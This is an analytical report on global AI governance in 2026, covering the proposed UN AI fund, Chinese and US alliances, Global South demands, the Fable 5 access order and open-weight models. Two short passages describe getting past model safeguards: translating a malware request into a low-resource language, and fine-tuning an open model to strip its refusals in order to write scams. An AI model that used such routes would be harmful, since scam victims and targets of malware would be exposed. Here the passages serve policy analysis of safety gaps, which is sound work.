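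The most practical result came on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, when AI centres from several continents founded a UN-backed network for capacity-building at the headquarters of the World Trade Organization. The signatories included institutions from Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Senegal and Viet Nam, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, whose centre led the preparations with partners in India and Senegal. The members plan shared courses and wider access to open computing and data. If they carry this out, a ministry in Guinea could train staff on material that others have already paid for. It is harder to settle how much computing time the members will share, and with whom.

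Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN can help most by connecting such efforts, an approach called "Dialogue of Dialogues". Among other formats, it recommends compute coalitions, in which countries pool machines and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. Its examples include Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Such coalitions seem most promising where at least one member has a lot to share, since countries without AI chips can pool their purchasing power but not compute.

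### The Global Fund for AI

The advisory body wanted a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres sent to the Assembly, sets out a plan for this. It sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few AI specialists and usually no AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic compute, often at a university, and a few pilot projects in fields such as health or farming. Tier 4 countries develop leading models.

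The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and aim to move a group of countries to tier 1 within two to four years. Each country would get a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, compute, data and models to adapt existing AI and join negotiations about it. A national AI centre would look after the shared equipment and lead the training. Independent experts would assess proposals, and some grants would depend on results. Guterres modelled much of this on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002.

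The proposed initial commitment was $1 billion to $3 billion. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres named the top of that range as the target and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", as Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported. The sum isn't large for the recipients either. The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries (least developed, landlocked or small island states), so an even split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for a training programme, some datasets and a modest amount of compute, which is all the plan promises, but it would barely affect the global distribution of compute.

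Every source of money in the plan is voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, and technology platforms might also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion from platforms would require donations on $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower. The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Passengers have to pay that charge, however, while a platform could stop donating after a bad quarter. AI development bonds would also let the fund spend future contributions early, but only once donors have made binding pledges.

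Guterres has kept asking for the fund. In Shanghai in July 2026, he complained that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the private money flowing into AI, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). On 23 November, more than two years after the advisory body's recommendation, the UN's news service still described the fund as something he "has proposed", in a report that allAfrica republished as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The fund will lose its most prominent advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026.

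Some funding is coming through other channels. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun to carry out their AI 10 Billion Initiative, starting with five countries. In 2025, a conference on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Guterres warns in his report that several such announcements had no clear source of funding, and that even a fund covering all of Africa might leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

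### What China and the United States offer

China and the United States have each built their own grouping outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed China's, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai. In WAICO, the Chinese government presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build AI at home and narrow the "intelligence gap", and contrasts this approach with an exclusive club.

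Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy experts, held a few days after the signing under rules that keep speakers anonymous. Speakers noted that WAICO had no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. One suggestion was that China has done more for capacity-building by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. If so, a poor country gains little by signing, because it can download the models anyway. Signing might give it a voice in the organisation's later decisions, and perhaps early access to training or compute if China ties these to membership.

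The American counterpart is Pax Silica, an initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at a Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a looser Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI.

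In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements under Pax Silica, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The total would be at most $150 million, a twentieth of Guterres's target. The money is for a digital system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, beginning with Panama's ports and customs. A country with a busy port or a lithium mine might benefit, but a country with neither seems unlikely to.

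According to the same discussion, many signatories want Washington to reassure them that they will keep their access to American frontier models. They had become nervous after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and neither the partnership statement nor Pax Silica seems to have reassured them. A binding guarantee of supply would be worth more to most countries than either grouping's current programme. Several participants also worried that the two groupings would push everyone else towards picking a side.

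### "Mere users"

By September 2026, demands for more than access to AI had become a main theme at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with statements from five delegations four years earlier. At a Security Council session on frontier AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries must be more than "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their receiving standards they had not helped write, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

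Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, replied in the Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

Barbados made a more specific demand two months later, when it hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a small state should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". Her proposal is an example of what a buyer could seek under "mutually agreed terms". A country of under 300,000 people has little bargaining power to obtain such a clause alone, but a region that negotiated together might be able to get one.

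Wagner's complaint also points to a weakness in the UN's own plan, which could entrench the concentration it is meant to relieve. For the poorest countries, Guterres's report recommends a little local compute supplemented by "cloud-based solutions", and the reuse of models that others have trained. Much of the fund's money could therefore go to the few companies that already dominate cloud services and chips. Some of these companies might also donate to the fund, and donors would sit on its steering committee. The report anticipates this and calls for advice from civil society "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Chatham House raises a similar concern about the Dialogue. It suggests holding future sessions alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, where industry has a large presence, but only with safeguards against undue corporate influence.

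This justifies strict purchasing rules better than it justifies having no fund. A tier 0 country lacks the money and electricity for either a rented cloud or a national supercomputer, but with a dozen trained engineers it could at least compare suppliers, run an open-weight model and notice a bad contract. The scientific panel's November brief on capacity-building, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, supports a modest start of this kind. It finds that narrow tools for health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits.

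Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, as an option between renting computing power and owning it. Governments, companies and philanthropies would together use the pools to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The machines in a Caribbean pool could be under Caribbean law, and the region's governments could own them, but the chips would still be imported.

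## Where wider access and frontier safety conflict

Before the Geneva Dialogue, the United Nations spent six months asking what it should work on and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

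### How much the consultation shows

The consultation form, reproduced in the OECD's reply (2026), let respondents tick up to four of seven themes, in no order. "Ranked" is therefore probably the wrong word, and the theme in first place is most likely the one that the largest share of a group ticked. If, for example, 80% of governments ticked capacity-building and 78% ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though at least 58% of governments had ticked both.

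The UN also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", which concerns a respondent's own plans. A ministry that needs trained staff might tick capacity-building even if it worries more about misuse. The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", covers a biased hiring tool as well as a model that escapes its developer's control, so respondents who ticked it did not necessarily support the frontier-safety framing.

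ITU gives no percentages and doesn't say how many governments replied. Anyone could take part, including individuals, as the United Nations (2026) noted in June, so the results can't represent world opinion.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. If most groups outside government put safety first, many of the people asking for it probably live in the Global South, which counts against the simple idea that rich countries want safety and poor ones want access. Civil society groups often want access as well. The Global South Alliance (2026), for example, urged the Dialogue to advance financing and capacity-building and to support ways of tracking the money.

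Access was the easier subject for diplomats. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares delegations' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Delegations also said little about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. *Dialogue as Governance* identifies universal access, along with the capability to set conditions on it, as the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

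The co-chairs' summary fits that judgement. One of the four thematic sessions was on safety, but none of the four areas of convergence that the UN Innovation Network lists is about severe harm from frontier AI.

### The dispute over priorities

Some critics regard AI governance, including its safety agenda, as a mostly Northern project. The Tech Global Institute told the UN that Global North frameworks and priorities still dominate the debate, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants to apply to AI the climate-law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states must act but rich ones have greater duties. This might mean heavy duties for the countries and companies that have profited most from the digital economy, and lighter ones for a start-up in Dhaka.

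A related fear is that safety rules could preserve the leaders' advantage, partly because of cost and partly because companies with frontier models have designed many of the tests. The United Nations panel notes that developers also set their own thresholds for withholding a model, without standard evaluations or outside verification. If governments made those thresholds conditions for entering the market, latecomers would have to meet standards that their competitors set. This is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules, but not to go without rules. The Tech Global Institute wants regional AI audit units and support for tests in many languages, rather than fewer safeguards.

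Andrea Miotti and Herbie Bradley made the opposite complaint about the Paris statement, that governments had neglected safety. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that it would be "inexcusably derelict" for governments not to prepare for the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a few years.

Severe AI risks would also affect poor countries. The UN panel judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less local resilience and capacity to limit the damage. For example, a gang that used AI to break into payment systems could do more lasting harm in a country with only a dozen incident responders than in Germany.

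Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, reject the assumption that more access is good in itself. They note that the Dialogue placed opportunities and capacity divides ahead of safety and human rights. They argue that this obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether AI works in development projects at all. Some projects clearly have worked, such as the eye screening in India, but a fund should ask whether AI works in each project before paying for it. Aneja and Gupta also want mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, so their position is closer to the safety camp's than their language suggests.

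Others think access and safety depend on each other. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair in Geneva, called for AI to become a "global public good" with "safety by design". According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads a research institute in Shanghai, said the uneven spread of infrastructure and frontier models leaves countries of the Global South without the capacity to evaluate systems, audit their security or set standards. On this view, a country that cannot build or adapt AI will also struggle to notice when AI is unsafe.

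### Safeguards in less-used languages

If access and safety depend on each other, some work on access should also make AI safer. The clearest evidence comes from the UN panel, which reports that current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resourced languages (those with little machine-readable text) than in English. This is likely because developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with examples in English and a few other major languages, and the refusals don't fully carry over to other languages.

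This weakness also affects people who do not speak those languages. Someone in Ohio could translate a request for malware into one of them, submit it and translate the answer back. A dataset that helps a model refuse such requests in that language would therefore protect people in Ohio too.

Even well-translated safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms in local languages. A filter designed around American bank fraud might miss it, though an engineer in Nairobi would probably recognise it quickly.

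The argument that wider access and safety depend on each other is therefore strong for language data, local testing and trained staff, but much weaker for hardware and access to the most capable models. A new data centre does not by itself make a model refuse dangerous requests. Wider access to a very capable model also gives more people the means to misuse it, perhaps years before a poor country has a safety institute. Keeping the model out of that country would offer only partial protection, since criminals can attack from abroad.

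The panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. It suggests that better access to compute, regional development and investment in languages would still make lagging countries less dependent. Two episodes in 2026 illustrated such restrictions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was far better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing, which aimed to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable tool. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These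 findings support Anthropic's caution more than they support the hope that the model will greatly help defenders.

At first only US participants could join. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing frustration about this from foreign diplomats.

Countries outside the programme could still benefit when a participant repaired widely used software. A bank in Lusaka, for example, would be safer after installing the update. But an American participant would have no particular reason to check the bank's own code or Zambia's tax portal, so the restriction delayed those defending these systems as well as those attacking them.

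### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

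ARI's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* explains that the restriction applied to employees as well as customers, and to citizens of allies such as Britain and Canada. Anthropic responded by disabling both models entirely, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality. Americans therefore lost access too, although the restriction did not apply to them.

The reasons for the order are disputed. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) attributes it to disagreements over whether Fable 5 was safe to deploy. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government acted on a third party's claim, without notice or published criteria, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees a pattern of pressure on a company that had refused to let its software be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous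 weapons. Tanner and colleagues note that ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to new models before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

Nationality was an odd test if the motive was safety, since an American can misuse a model as easily as a Canadian can, and a hospital in Toronto is no more dangerous than one in Boston. A nationality rule makes more sense as protection against foreign spies or armies, but it may fail even there. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos despite restrictions.

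Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance broke in 2013, compares the "embargo" on Anthropic's models to that episode. President Obama assured Americans then that the surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else and led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. The distrust lasted for years. Kerry thinks even a short-term embargo likewise brands allies as adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarised the likely message to foreign governments as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

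Few governments can follow that advice on their own. Kerry counts about 46 countries that have put public money into a total of about 135 sovereign AI projects, which leaves roughly 147 of the UN's 193 members without such a project.

While the order was in force, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed at the G7 summit in France that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the latest frontier models, according to CEPA. Chicago Policy Review warns of "export-grade intelligence", a system in which different countries receive different versions of the same American models. Under such a system, close allies would probably get reasonably good access, while a low-income country of little strategic interest to Washington would probably be among the last to get access, however harmless its intended uses.

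Several critics of the June order accept that governments need some power over dangerous models. Brad Carson, ARI's president, says the US government must be able to block a model in extraordinary circumstances, but through a clear, rules-based process. Kerry wants legislation and joint reviews of leading models with the G7 and the international network of safety institutes. Published criteria and a notice period would help countries that depend on American AI a great deal, even if the power to block remained. With 60 days' notice, for example, a clinic might be able to change suppliers, which it could not do over a weekend.

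### Open-weight models as a way around the supplier

An open-weight model avoids this kind of cutoff because the user has a copy. The UN panel gives the main trade-offs:

| | Closed model, used through an API | Open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No |
| Where do sensitive data go? | Usually to the supplier's servers | They can stay in the country |
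| How much control do outsiders have? | None | Medium |
| Can the developer limit misuse? | As far as anyone can, but still not enough | Hardly at all |

Suppose a health ministry downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on records of difficult pregnancies. The records never leave the ministry, and no foreign official can switch the model off. A fraud ring in the same city downloads the same model and fine-tunes it to drop its refusals and write convincing scams in the local language. The developer cannot see either of them. If the developer later discovers that the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

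In Geneva, Song presented open-source AI as the Global South's way to get systems that fit local needs. Many of these models are Chinese. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said some firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, or are mixing the two. CEPA adds that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, will likely match its capabilities within months, and are beyond the reach of American export controls. If so, the June order may have encouraged some foreign users to switch to a model with fewer guardrails, a poor result for both safety and access.

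Open weights have a safety advantage too. Some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest need access to its internal activity. The panel notes that outsiders can check those methods on a closed model only if the developer gives a trusted evaluator deeper access. Researchers in Kampala can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, if they have the hardware and skills. A regional audit unit like the one the Tech Global Institute proposes could test such a model in ten local languages before any ministry adopted it.

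The balance between wider access and safety depends on how capable the models are. For crop advice or translation, the benefits of an open-weight model easily outweigh the risks. The panel is more worried about open-weight models that become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure, because their developers could not monitor misuse or intervene.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, and this gap matters for poor countries. Under restricted releases such as Project Glasswing, selected defenders use those months to repair software. Defenders in a country outside the programme get no early access, but they face the same attackers once similar abilities are freely available. Admitting a few trusted security teams from Africa, Asia and Latin America would serve both access and safety, with much less risk than a general release.

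### Export controls and third countries

US chip controls mainly target China, but they can also limit what other countries buy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and capped sales of advanced chips to most of them at roughly 50,000 per country through 2027. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. The cap would have constrained countries with large plans, such as India or the Gulf states. For the poorest countries, which would not have come near the cap, restrictions on models may matter more than restrictions on chips, because they can actually use models.

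China may soon make its models harder to obtain. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Participants in the Brookings discussion had already noticed Chinese companies moving towards staged, partly open releases under commercial pressure.

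The draft would let a government keep a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but the government might need Beijing's approval before a Chinese company could install a restricted model in its national data centre. The controls would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs, although suppliers can cut off these forms of access most easily.
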